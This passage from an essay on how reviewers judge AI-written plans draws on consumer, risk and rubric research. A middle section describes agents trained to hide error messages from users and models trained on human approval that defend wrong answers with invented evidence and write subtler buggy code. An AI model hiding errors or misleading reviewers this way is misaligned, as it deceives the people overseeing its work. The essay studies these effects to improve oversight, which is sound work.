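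Carrying features over could also help explain why later brands with nonalignable advantages failed to overtake the first brand in Zhang and Markman's experiments. People may have found those advantages hard to weigh, or they may have assumed that the first brand had them too. With AI plans, researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking reviewers afterwards whether Plan A tests its backup. Reviewers who carried the test over would say yes, while those who gave it little weight would say they didn't know.

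There is little evidence that people carry features over from one option to another when they compare them. When Hafner and colleagues asked people to fill in missing details about two boilers, people copied the other boiler's value only slightly more often than chance. Research on false memories found the opposite tendency, with people more often inventing a contrasting feature than a matching one.

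An experiment with cars also counts against the idea. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003), 83 psychology students read the transcript of an invented radio program. All of them learned that a car called Brand A cost under $12,000 and had three good features, such as an excellent repair record. Some also read about Brand B, a car in the same price range with six good features that the description of Brand A didn't cover. On a scale from −4 to +4, students rated Brand A 1.29 on average when they read about it alone and 0.66 when they also read about Brand B. If they had credited Brand A with Brand B's good features, its rating should have gone up.

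Sanbonmatsu and colleagues argue that the second description reminded students of other things that matter in a car. Students who read only about Brand A tended to name its three features as the important ones in any car, while those who read about both didn't. But the researchers accept that Brand A may also have seemed worse because Brand B sounded so good.

Neither experiment is a fair test for plans, because a product's features are only loosely connected. You can infer little about a car's repair record from its horsepower, whereas a backup test has an obvious role in a migration. The theory therefore predicts that people are more likely to assume one option shares a feature of the other when comparing plans than when comparing cars, but no known experiment has tested this. On present evidence, Plan D's backup test seems more likely to make reviewers notice that Plan A lacks one than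 to make them assume Plan A has one.

### The car that won't start

If neither plan tests the backup, reviewers have to notice the gap without help. People are bad at this even when warned that a list is incomplete. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978. It used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, to show why a car might not start. The tree had six main branches, each with more specific causes below it, and a seventh category for all other problems.

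Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each category causes. One group saw the full tree, and two others saw trees with three branches removed. The researchers told every group that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

| Share of failures | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 students) |
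|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct share for "all other problems" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The last row assumes that all the failures from the missing branches should move to "all other problems". The branches missing from the first pruned tree accounted for 39 of every 100 failures. Students moved only about 6 of those 39 to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they could still see. With the second pruned tree, they moved about 15 of 53 to "all other problems".

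A second study replicated the result and found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures were less common. This is worrying for AI-written plans that list what could go wrong. If reviewers react the same way, they won't suspect that a danger is missing from the list, and its omission will make the whole plan seem safer.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience also underestimated the missing branches, giving "all other problems" 21.5% when the correct figure was 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. But there were only 29 mechanics in total, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

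Each person in these experiments saw only one tree, so the lack of a counterpart in a second tree can't explain why they overlooked the missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994) consider three other explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which category a cause belongs in (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters (credibility). When reviewers overlook steps missing from an AI plan, reminding them of common safeguards would help if the problem is availability. If the problem is credibility, they need to know how often the AI system leaves out important steps.

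### Judging by what is on the page

Consumer researchers use the term "omission neglect" for this insensitivity to missing information. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues summarize a 1992 study in which people who knew little or a moderate amount about cameras rated a camera just as highly, and just as confidently, whether its description covered a few good features or many. They became more cautious only when something alerted them that important facts were missing.

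The 2003 experiments suggest why. In one, 171 students read one of two sets of four comments about a bicycle, then listed the features that matter most in judging any bicycle. On average, they named 2.25 features from the set they had read and 1.23 from the other. The gap was about as large when the comments were unfavorable. The 18 students who knew most about bicycles showed no clear preference for the features they had read about, but that group was small. Similarly, a reviewer who has just read a plan about downtime and server speed may conclude that those are the main things to worry about in a migration.

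This habit is partly sensible, because people in ordinary conversation mention what is relevant, so a listener can assume that whatever they mention is important. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues accept that this assumption may have influenced their students, but doubt that it is the whole explanation, because the most knowledgeable students should have made it too. A reviewer should make the same assumption about an AI system only if the system reliably mentions what matters.

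People can allow for missing facts once they have thought about what else might be relevant. In another of the 2003 experiments, 98 business students read about three good features of a car, then divided 100% of importance among a list of features before rating the car. When the list had only those three features and "all other attributes", students gave the three a total of 80.8%. When the list had nine named features, the same three got 34.7%, and students rated the car much lower (0.31 against 1.65, again on a scale from −4 to +4), even though they had learned nothing new about it.

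When an outcome is near, reviewers may be more likely to notice missing safeguards but give less weight to unmatched risks. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports studies in which people were more likely to notice omissions when a judgment concerned the near future or when they were thinking concretely. As described earlier, Malkoc and colleagues found that nonalignable differences count for more when outcomes are distant. If both results apply to AI review, a user approving a migration for this afternoon would be more likely to ask about the backup than a user approving one for next year, but would give the password less weight.

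### Does training move flaws out of sight?

Reviewers' judgments also influence the outputs that later reviewers see. If developers train an AI system to produce whatever reviewers approve, its remaining flaws could increasingly be the kinds that reviewers miss.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when reviewers see only part of what an AI system does. In its main example, an agent tries to install software and can redirect error messages so the user never sees them. Two attempts fail, but only one log shows the error. The user prefers the attempt with the clean log, so training rewards the agent for hiding errors.

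Their model assumes that a reviewer uses the log to guess what happened. If G(s) is the true value of a series of events s, and B(s | o) is the probability that the reviewer gives to those events after seeing the log o, then the attempt appears to be worth

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

where the sum covers everything that might have happened. The probability that the reviewer prefers log o to log o′ is σ(β[V(o) − V(o′)]), where β measures how consistently the reviewer picks the better-looking attempt. With β = 1, this is the same formula as before, but with apparent values in place of true ones.

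In the migration example, suppose that copying every customer record is worth 2 points and that losing some of them subtracts 4. A reviewer who sees a short log with no errors thinks there is a 90% chance that every record was copied, so the migration looks worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 points.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records lost | The error | −4 | −4 |
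| Records lost | No errors, because the agent hid them | −4 | +1.4 |
| All records copied | No errors | +2 | +1.4 |
| All records copied, with time spent on needless proof | A long list of successful checks | +1.7 | +1.7 |

A reward model trained on these reviewers' choices would learn the apparent values, so it would score a hidden failure 5.4 points above an honest one. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The reward model would also score the long list of checks above the short log, even though the checks waste time and lower the true value by 0.3 points. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent gives up true value to make a better impression.

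Suspicious reviewers would still reward the agent for hiding errors. A reviewer who thinks a clean log has only a 10% chance of being accurate would value the hidden failure at −3.4, which is still higher than −4. The incentive disappears only if reviewers are certain that a clean log means failure.

Lang and colleagues prove that this problem is general when the same events always produce the same log. Training then favors the agent whose work looks best. If that agent performs worse than the truly best one, the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger, because it looks at least as good. For any agent, this gap equals the average overestimate of its work minus the average underestimate. Reviewers must therefore overestimate the favored agent's work more than the best agent's (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both.

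The argument assumes that reviewers don't know how the agent usually behaves. A reviewer who knew exactly how often the agent hid errors, and reasoned perfectly, would discount clean logs by the right amount, but Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic. They also show that if developers know what reviewers believe when seeing each log, the developers can sometimes, but not always, infer the reviewers' true values from their choices.

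Reviewers in this model give full weight to everything they can see, whereas those in the earlier attention-factor calculation saw the password but gave it less than full weight. Xing's later work addresses this second kind of failure.

### More convincing without being more correct

Lang and colleagues cite an experiment with human reviewers as evidence that training can have this effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models, now well out of date, some to answer questions about long passages and others to write programs. They used 250 questions and 250 programming problems to compare the models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes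 to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

Training hardly changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved more of them and made more mistakes.

| | Increase in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, trained on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
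| Answers, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Each question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The reviewers had reason to try, since they earned more for correct judgments.

The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, passed the tests reviewers wrote, and contained fewer of the common errors people usually look for. This is the clearest sign that the remaining flaws were now ones reviewers weren't checking for.

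The programming result partly follows from how Wen and colleagues set up the training. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. Reviewers in a pilot study mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The reward therefore couldn't detect faults that only harder tests would reveal. It was still a good stand-in for a reviewer, because it correlated with reviewers' verdicts almost as well as two reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63). The question-answering models learned from real human judgments, so this criticism doesn't apply to them.

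Reviewers in this experiment saw one output at a time, so it doesn't show that training increases risks with no counterpart in a competing output in particular. Time pressure and persuasive writing are enough to explain the reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers also neglect risks with no counterpart, training could produce outputs that exploit this in the same way.

### Selection without intent

Selection can produce much of this pattern without the model trying to fool people, although words like "mislead" and "deceive" suggest that it is trying. Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended, meaning that developers didn't ask for it.

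Suppose that, of 1,000 AI-written programs, 600 are correct, 200 have an obvious bug and 200 have a subtle one. Reviewers approve every correct program, 10% of those with obvious bugs and 80% of those with subtle bugs. They therefore approve 180 of the 400 faulty programs, or 45%. A developer then trains a new model to write programs like the 780 that passed. If the new model reproduces that mix, 89% of its faulty programs will have subtle bugs, and equally skilled reviewers will approve 72% of its faulty programs. They will seem much worse at catching bugs, even though nobody has tried to hide any.

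But this kind of filtering should also improve the programs, because the share of correct ones rises from 60% to 77%. Wen and colleagues found almost no improvement. To measure how often reviewers approved wrong outputs, they used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase in that rate.

A slightly different form of selection fits better, in which training strengthens any change in a model's behavior that wins more approval. In the example, fixing an obvious bug raises a program's chance of approval from 10% to 100%, and replacing it with a subtle bug raises it to 80%. A small model that can't solve a hard problem may often make a subtler mistake by chance but hardly ever produce a correct solution. Training would then mostly reward it for subtler mistakes.

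Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a program that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code after a certain trigger, but it did no better than chance on the new models. We would expect this if the new models had no hidden intention to detect, but the probe may have learned something specific to the deliberately trained model.

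If the training data came from choices between pairs of plans, selection would affect the five kinds of hidden risk differently. It could favor plans with a password risk that reviewers underweight, plans that don't mention a leftover database copy, and plans that describe permanent access as "continuous". It would neither favor nor disfavor the untested backup and the immediate deletion as long as every plan had both.

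## Can a fixed list of questions make risks comparable?

A company could require every migration plan to answer the same questions, such as what access outsiders get and for how long. Plan A's answer might be a permanent administrator password, and Plan B's might be no access. The password previously had no counterpart in Plan B, but both plans now have a value on the same dimension, which makes the difference between them alignable.

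| Question | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the website stay offline? | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| What access do outsiders get, and for how long? | Administrator password, permanent | None |
| Who tests the backup before the move? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What copies of the data remain afterwards? | Not checked | Not checked |
| When does the company delete the old database? | As soon as the copying ends | As soon as the copying ends |

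The entries in the last three rows match, so they give a reviewer no reason to prefer either plan. But they show the untested backup and the early deletion, which a reviewer can object to in both plans.

The table works only if reviewers treat Plan B's lack of outside access as a property of the plan, the way people treat a convertible's lack of a roof as a property of the car. A reviewer who has just read a question about outside access may well see "none" as Plan B's access policy, but another may see it as an empty cell. No known experiment has tested this with AI-written plans.

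### "None", "not stated" and "not checked"

The entry "none" means someone has gone through all of Plan B's steps and found no outside access. "Not stated" means someone read the plan and found no answer, and "not checked" means nobody has looked. Only someone who reads or runs Plan B's script will find the unencrypted copy of the database it leaves behind. Writing "none" in that row because the plan mentions no copies would give the company false assurance.

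An answer of "none" is also good for some questions, such as outside access, and bad for others, such as backup tests. A table that had "none" in every gap would therefore make plans with unmentioned dangers look too safe and plans with unmentioned safeguards look too risky. In the earlier scoring example, a plan lost 3 points for an untested backup, so a reviewer should subtract the full 3 for "none". A reviewer who skips the gap subtracts nothing, but if half the plans that don't mention a test include one anyway, "not stated" should lose a plan 1.5 points.

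The entries also call for different responses. A user can ask the agent about something the plan doesn't state, but someone has to read an unchecked script or run it on test data. Marking the gap may not prompt either response, since the shoppers Kivetz and Simonson studied sometimes dismissed a gap when they liked the option.

### Evidence from shoppers and patients

Shared labels can make unlike features seem comparable. *Consumer decision making and variety of offerings* (Herrmann, Heitmann and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments with a virtual car configurator, a program in which people choose a car's options. The alignability of the options was decisive in how people handled a larger range. The researchers could also produce what they call "pseudoalignability" just by relabeling the options.

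This is the closest known test of the mechanism behind the table, because relabeling leaves the options themselves unchanged. But the participants were choosing cars, not looking for dangers. Labels can also make options seem more comparable than they are, hence the "pseudo". For example, a carmaker could rename a sunroof, a towbar and heated seats "Comfort 1", "Comfort 2" and "Comfort 3", which would make them look like steps on a scale even though they are no more alike than before.

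Gourville and Soman (2005), in *Overchoice and Assortment Type*, compared product ranges that vary along one dimension with ranges that vary along several at once. A brand can lose customers by adding products that differ along several dimensions. *The impacts of assortment size and assortment type on perceived assortment variety* (Huaman-Ramirez and Mejia, 2020) reports that in one case, the brand's share of choices fell from 53% to 40% as its range grew from one product to five. Gourville and Soman attribute the effect to mental overload and the expectation of regret, and found that presenting the information more simply reduced it. An agent that offers five plans, each with a different safeguard, might discourage users in the same way, and showing the plans in a table might help. However, a brand's share doesn't show whether people chose well.

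Research on medicines comes closer to measuring that. A drug facts box is a one-page table that gives the chance of each benefit and side effect with and without a drug. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested it in two randomized trials in 2009. In one, people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, and 109 of them also got the boxes while 122 got the standard small print (Wiencke, *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*). Of those who got the boxes, 70% recognized that one drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of those who got the small print. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) adds that 68% of the people with the boxes chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those with the small print.

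The other trial concerned drugs for preventing heart disease. With the box, 72% of people correctly judged how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack. Without it, 9% did, and 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

These are big effects, but the boxes gave people facts as well as a layout. Drug advertisements rarely include figures on how well a drug works, so the people without boxes often had nothing to compare. The trials are therefore more like the untested backup, which neither plan mentions, than the password. They suggest that a table can help a lot when it requires information that both options leave out.

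Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 UK residents the same facts as either a table or prose. The topics were antibiotics for children's ear infections and flu vaccines for older adults. Table readers understood 0.39 standard deviations more, which puts the average table reader ahead of about 65% of prose readers. Six weeks later, they remembered more by a smaller margin, 0.12 standard deviations. The layout did not affect which treatment people would recommend, but Brick and colleagues had deliberately picked treatments with no clear best choice. Their prose also gave figures for people with and without treatment, so the differences were alignable in both versions. The experiment therefore measures how much a table helps when the facts already line up.

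Professionals may benefit too, but the evidence is mixed. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* covers five trials of summaries for people who write clinical guidelines. In one small trial, adding a table to a research review raised the share of participants who correctly answered a question about risk from 44% to 93%. Two other studies found no significant difference between formats.

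A sentence beside "not checked" about what an unread script could do might make reviewers more cautious. Schwartz and Woloshin describe a trial with 2,944 people in which a brief explanation of why the safety of new drugs is uncertain had a similar effect. When an older drug worked just as well as a newly approved one, 53% of people who read the explanation chose the older drug, compared with 34% of those who didn't. The researchers co-founded a company, Informulary, and held shares in it.

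### Asking annotators about harm separately

AI developers have tried something similar with preference labels. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked competing answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asked how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer would rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal would rank higher for harmlessness.

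The safety label can also record a flaw that both answers share, which cancels out in a comparison. Dai and colleagues use the labels and the harmlessness rankings to train a separate cost model, in which a cost above zero means unsafe. If A is more harmful than B and annotators have marked both unsafe, the penalty that training tries to minimize is

−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(C(A)) − log σ(C(B))

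where C is an answer's cost. The first term depends only on the gap, as in an ordinary reward model, but the other two depend on each cost by itself.

| Costs that the model assigns | Penalty from the comparison | Penalty from the two labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = −1, B = −3 (both look safe) | 0.13 | 4.36 | 4.49 |
| A = 3, B = 1 (both look unsafe) | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

An ordinary reward model would treat these two rows as equally good, whereas the cost model learns that both answers are bad. If annotators marked both migration plans unsafe because neither tests its backup, the cost model could learn from that too, even without seeing a plan that does. But the annotators would first have to notice the omission, and one of the categories would have to cover it.

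Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of safety judgments when they made the two separately, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers inspected a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones. Clearer questions could raise both agreement and approval without helping annotators notice more harms, and the researchers didn't plant known risks to test whether annotators caught more of them.

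The trained models' rate of harmful answers to the test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds. A model trained on single preferences improved much less on harmlessness, but it was also trained with a different method, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset, could help because it includes both separate and single preferences for the same answers. Researchers could compare pairs in which only one answer contains a certain harm with pairs in which both contain it to different degrees. If the lack of a counterpart in the other answer makes people overlook a harm, separate questions should change more verdicts in the first group.

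### Rubrics for AI judges

Since 2025, much of the work on lists has concerned rubrics, sets of criteria for grading an answer. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), HealthBench uses an AI model to grade medical conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. Developers also use rubrics to produce scores for training other models.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a rubric helps AI judges compare two answers. The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of answers, favoring pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each request, people wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions without seeing the answers. AI judges then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human-written one.

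| Share of pairs judged correctly | No rubric | AI judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, safety pairs only | 33.8% | 31.3% | 95.0% |

Newer models have since replaced these, but the last two rows are still useful. DeepSeek's own rubrics made it much more accurate overall but no better on safety. Zhang and colleagues found that models often leave out the most important criterion in safety cases, that the answer should be a refusal.

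These figures come from AI judges scoring answers, so they don't show what human reviewers would catch. The closest evidence on people is a code review experiment by Braz and colleagues, in which giving reviewers a checklist added no clear benefit beyond asking them to look for security problems.

Here too, agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clearer rubric wording made AI judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

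### What the list leaves out

If the company's list had no question about outside access, a completed table could make Plan A look thoroughly checked. Similarly, people who saw an incomplete fault tree underestimated the causes it left out.

AI-written rubrics can have large gaps. Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics from five automated methods with human-written ones and found that the automated rubrics covered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Even the longest, which averaged 15 questions, missed about half. In one example, a user requested a program to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The human rubric required the answer to admit this. The AI's rubric instead checked for particular software libraries, and the judge that used it preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle every query.

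If a person writes the list before seeing the outputs, no single output can influence the questions, but unusual steps, such as giving a monitoring tool an administrator password, are hard to anticipate. An open row with the question "What does this plan do that the other does not?" could cover such steps. It wouldn't expose the untested backup, which needs a different question, such as "What would a careful plan include that neither of these does?"

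Researchers could plant two risks in a plan and write a list that covers only one. Some reviewers would see the plans as ordinary text, some would see the table alone, and the rest would see the table with both open questions. If lists distract people, reviewers with the table alone should report the uncovered risk less often than those with ordinary text. Detecting a drop from 40% to 25% would take about 150 reviewers in each group, roughly four times as many as Braz and colleagues had in their checklist study.

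### Trading a password for a few hours

A table could also make different kinds of harm look interchangeable. Suppose the row for outside access gave Plan A a risk score of 4 out of 5 and Plan B a 2. The password would then look like two extra points of risk to weigh against four fewer hours offline. But the company can't take back stolen customer records, whereas the website comes back after six hours.

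An experiment with coffee gives this worry some support. Huaman-Ramirez and Mejia showed 83 students a range of coffee pods. Some saw intensity numbers between 1 and 12, and others saw matching words, from "light" to "intense". Students rated the range as more varied when they saw the words (4.42 against 3.57 on a seven-point scale). Putting the coffees on a common numerical scale seems to have made the differences between them look smaller. The study was small and did not involve harm, but reviewers might react similarly to risk scores.

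The remedy is to keep scores out of the table. The table can give each plan's answer to the same question without a common unit, and a reviewer learns more from "permanent administrator password" than from "4 out of 5". Drug facts boxes similarly give a separate figure for each side effect and no overall danger score. Another row could show whether the company can undo the harm.

To test the objection, researchers could describe the access in words to half the reviewers and as a score to the rest, then vary how long Plan B keeps the website offline. If reviewers who read the description accepted the password only when Plan B kept the website offline for at least 40 hours, while those who saw the score accepted it at four hours, the common scale would have made the password look much less serious.

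### One grave row among many

Plan A might also be slightly cheaper, need less staff time and produce neater log files. It would then be better in four rows and worse in one, so a reviewer who counted rows would choose it. People seemed to choose this way when Kivetz and Simonson showed them complete tables of computers.

AI judges can make the same mistake even with a good list. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. Neither answer met that requirement, and the judge picked the one that satisfied four of the five criteria. Another judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it for its better explanation.

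A long list of risks can make a serious one easy to miss. Schwartz and Woloshin criticize an advertisement for the antidepressant add-on Abilify that listed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, among milder effects such as nausea and headache. In trials, 25% of people on the drug had akathisia, compared with 4% on a placebo.

Extra questions also cause false alarms. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested AI judges on answers that people had checked for claims the source text did not support.

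| Questions on the checklist | Sound answers passed | Flawed answers caught | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% | 75.9% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68.1% |

If 100 of 1,000 answers were flawed, a judge using a ten-question checklist would reject 624 answers, including 95 of the flawed ones. Without a checklist, it would reject 263, including 88 of the flawed ones. A person who had to look into every rejection might soon stop taking them seriously. The checklists were generic, and the judge using them penalized answers for combining facts from several passages, even though the task required it. A checklist written for database migrations might do better.

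One solution is to treat some rows as conditions that a plan must meet before anyone compares the other rows. Dai and colleagues used such a rule for their safety label, counting an answer as unsafe if it was harmful in any of 14 categories. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest separating hard requirements from soft ones.

Training can weaken the rule, though. Dai and colleagues first limited the cost of every answer, but this was too hard to enforce, so they limited the average instead. If the average only has to stay at or below zero, 99 answers with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 99. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit.

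An experiment on human reviewers could add rows that shouldn't affect their choice. Everyone would see the same password, along with either two or twelve trivial points in Plan A's favor. If more people chose Plan A when shown twelve, the small differences would be outweighing the serious one. Another group could see all twelve with the password at the top, under the heading "Reasons to reject this plan", to test whether a better layout is enough to fix the problem.

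### When the AI fills in the table

An agent that writes a plan may also fill in the table, and its entries could be wrong. Similarly, drug companies write the labels for their own products, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them. Schwartz and Woloshin give the example of Zometa, a drug for dangerously high calcium levels in cancer patients. Its label warned that an unapproved higher dose could damage the kidneys, but didn't mention that deaths in the trials rose from 19% to 33% at that dose. Drug facts boxes rely on the FDA's own review documents instead of the labels.

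Training could make an agent's entries less reliable. If reviewers usually approve plans that list "none" for outside access, and nobody checks the entry, training will reward writing "none" whether or not it is true. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing, but no known experiment has tested for this effect in tables that an AI system fills in about its own plan.

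The company could require every entry to cite the line of the plan or script that supports it, and have someone else check the entries. If one of ten entries is false, a person who checks three at random has only a 30% chance of finding it. It would be better to start with the rows where a false entry could do the most damage, such as outside access and leftover copies.

To test whether such tables do more harm than good, researchers could give reviewers the text of Plan A and a table that wrongly lists its outside access as "none". Some tables would cite a line for each entry, some would come with an independent check, and some would have neither. Another group would get only the text. If reviewers with an unchecked table missed the password more often than those with no table, the company would be better off without a table unless somebody checked the entries.

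## Can software or a second AI line outputs up for the reviewer?

A fixed list of questions covers only the risks its writer thought of. Software can instead find matching parts by comparing the outputs themselves. A line-by-line diff works when two texts are nearly identical, but AI answers to the same request often make the same points in different words.

### Finding the sentences that correspond

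Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, developed a method for reading tens or hundreds of AI answers together. Their method, Positional Diction Clustering, groups sentences from different answers if they share enough words and come at about the same point in each answer. It measures the similarity of two sentences, X and Y, as

(words of X found in Y + words of Y found in X) / (total words in X and Y)

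Every sentence starts as a group of its own. The program then takes pairs of sentences, the most similar first, and merges their groups if the two are close enough in both wording and position. It makes an exception if fewer than 70% of the sentences in the new group would come from different answers. This is roughly how it would treat the short versions of Plans A and B in the earlier diff:

| Pair of sentences | Similarity | Result |
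|---|---|---|
| "Copy the database to the new server", in both plans | 14/14 = 1.00 | Grouped |
| "Switch the website to the new server", in both plans | 14/14 = 1.00 | Grouped |
| "Keep the website offline for 2 hours" and "for 6 hours" | 12/14 = 0.86 | Grouped |
| The copying sentence and the switching sentence | 10/14 = 0.71 | Kept apart |
| The password sentence and its nearest match in Plan B | 3/15 = 0.20 | Left alone |

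The copying and switching sentences share most of their words, but merging them would put two sentences from each plan into one group. The password sentence shares only the word "the" with Plan B, so it stays in a group of one. The same sentence would match Plan C, which gives the tool "a temporary administrator password", with a score of 0.88.

Gero and colleagues built two displays from these groups. The first shows the answers in a grid and gives matching sentences the same color. The second lists the sentences group by group, one per line, and turns a word gray if the line above has the same word in the same place. With Plans A and C, the reviewer would see the password sentence from each plan, and in the second line only "temporary" would stay dark.

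The method compares wording, so it can miss matches that people could find by comparing the roles sentences play. Suppose Plan C instead read, "The vendor's agent signs in with a login that expires tonight". That sentence plays the same role as the one about the permanent password, but the similarity between them is only 0.21. The program would probably present both as unmatched, and the reviewer would have to connect them without help.

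*AbstractExplorer* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead matches text by purpose, a design based on structure-mapping theory. It helps researchers read 1,057 paper abstracts from a single conference. A language model first sorts the sentences into five kinds, such as methods and findings. It then cuts each sentence into phrases and gives each phrase one of nine roles, such as "participants" or "challenge".

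The display gives each role a color and groups sentences that contain the same two roles in the same order, with the most common pair first. Within a group, the program sorts sentences by longer sequences of roles and then by length. It then shifts the sentences sideways so that the second role starts at the same place on every line, which lets a reader compare phrases with the same role by reading down the column. In a version for migration plans, "a permanent administrator password" and "a login that expires tonight" could both have the role "access" and appear one above the other.

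Someone still has to choose the roles, which brings back part of the fixed list. Gu and colleagues chose theirs after labeling about 100 abstracts by hand, and a different kind of document would need different roles. Users can add a kind of sentence to look for, but they have to think of it first. The ordering is also a concern for safety review, because a sentence with an unusual structure comes near the end, and programmers in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues were less likely to find a bug when its file came last.

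ParaLib, an earlier tool, applies the same idea to code. According to Gu and colleagues, it gives the same color to parts of code examples that do the same job in different software libraries. Unlike a diff, it could match the waiting times in two versions of the refund program even if the versions share few lines.

### What people did with these displays

Gero and colleagues asked 24 graduate students to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4, both now far out of date. The students found more differences with the new displays than with a plain list. They also worked longer with the displays (9.7 minutes against 8.8), and those who worked longer tended to find more, so the displays may have helped partly by keeping people interested. The new interface also included other kinds of highlighting, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the clustering, though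 the clustering's colored grid was the most popular feature.

In an easier task, the same students chose and edited one of nine AI-written emails, and the new displays made no measurable difference to their speed or their satisfaction with the result. Comparing two short plans is probably more like this task than like one with 50 answers. The displays may be most useful when reading everything is impractical.

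Colors also changed what people read. One student stopped reading a sentence after seeing it had the same color as an earlier one. This saves time, but a reviewer doing it might mistake a permanent password for the temporary one they had just read about. Another student used the colors in the opposite way, reasoning that "if it's not color coded at all then it's probably a unique thing". Gero and colleagues hadn't expected this habit, which is the one a safety reviewer needs.

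The evidence for AbstractExplorer is more mixed than its designers suggest when they conclude that coloring, ordering and alignment work best together. In an eye-tracking study, 24 people had two minutes to skim the same 80 sentences in each version of the display they tried. Eleven preferred the version with all three features, six preferred the one with none, and five preferred the one with everything except alignment. Eleven found the full version the least demanding, and another eleven said the same of the plain one. These results come from passages of the paper quoted on Hypothesis, a website for annotating documents.

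According to further passages on Hypothesis, the eleven people who found the full version easiest enjoyed hard thinking less than the other eleven, and people who enjoy it less were more willing to let the colors guide them. Kivetz and Simonson found more circular preferences among shoppers who don't enjoy thinking hard, so the people most open to this kind of help may also need it most. They would also be the most likely to be misled if the program matched the wrong phrases.

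In the final study, 16 researchers explored the whole collection. They kept all the colors on for 91% of their reading time and lined sentences up on the second role for 66% of it. But the program starts with both settings on, so the researchers may have left them on out of habit.

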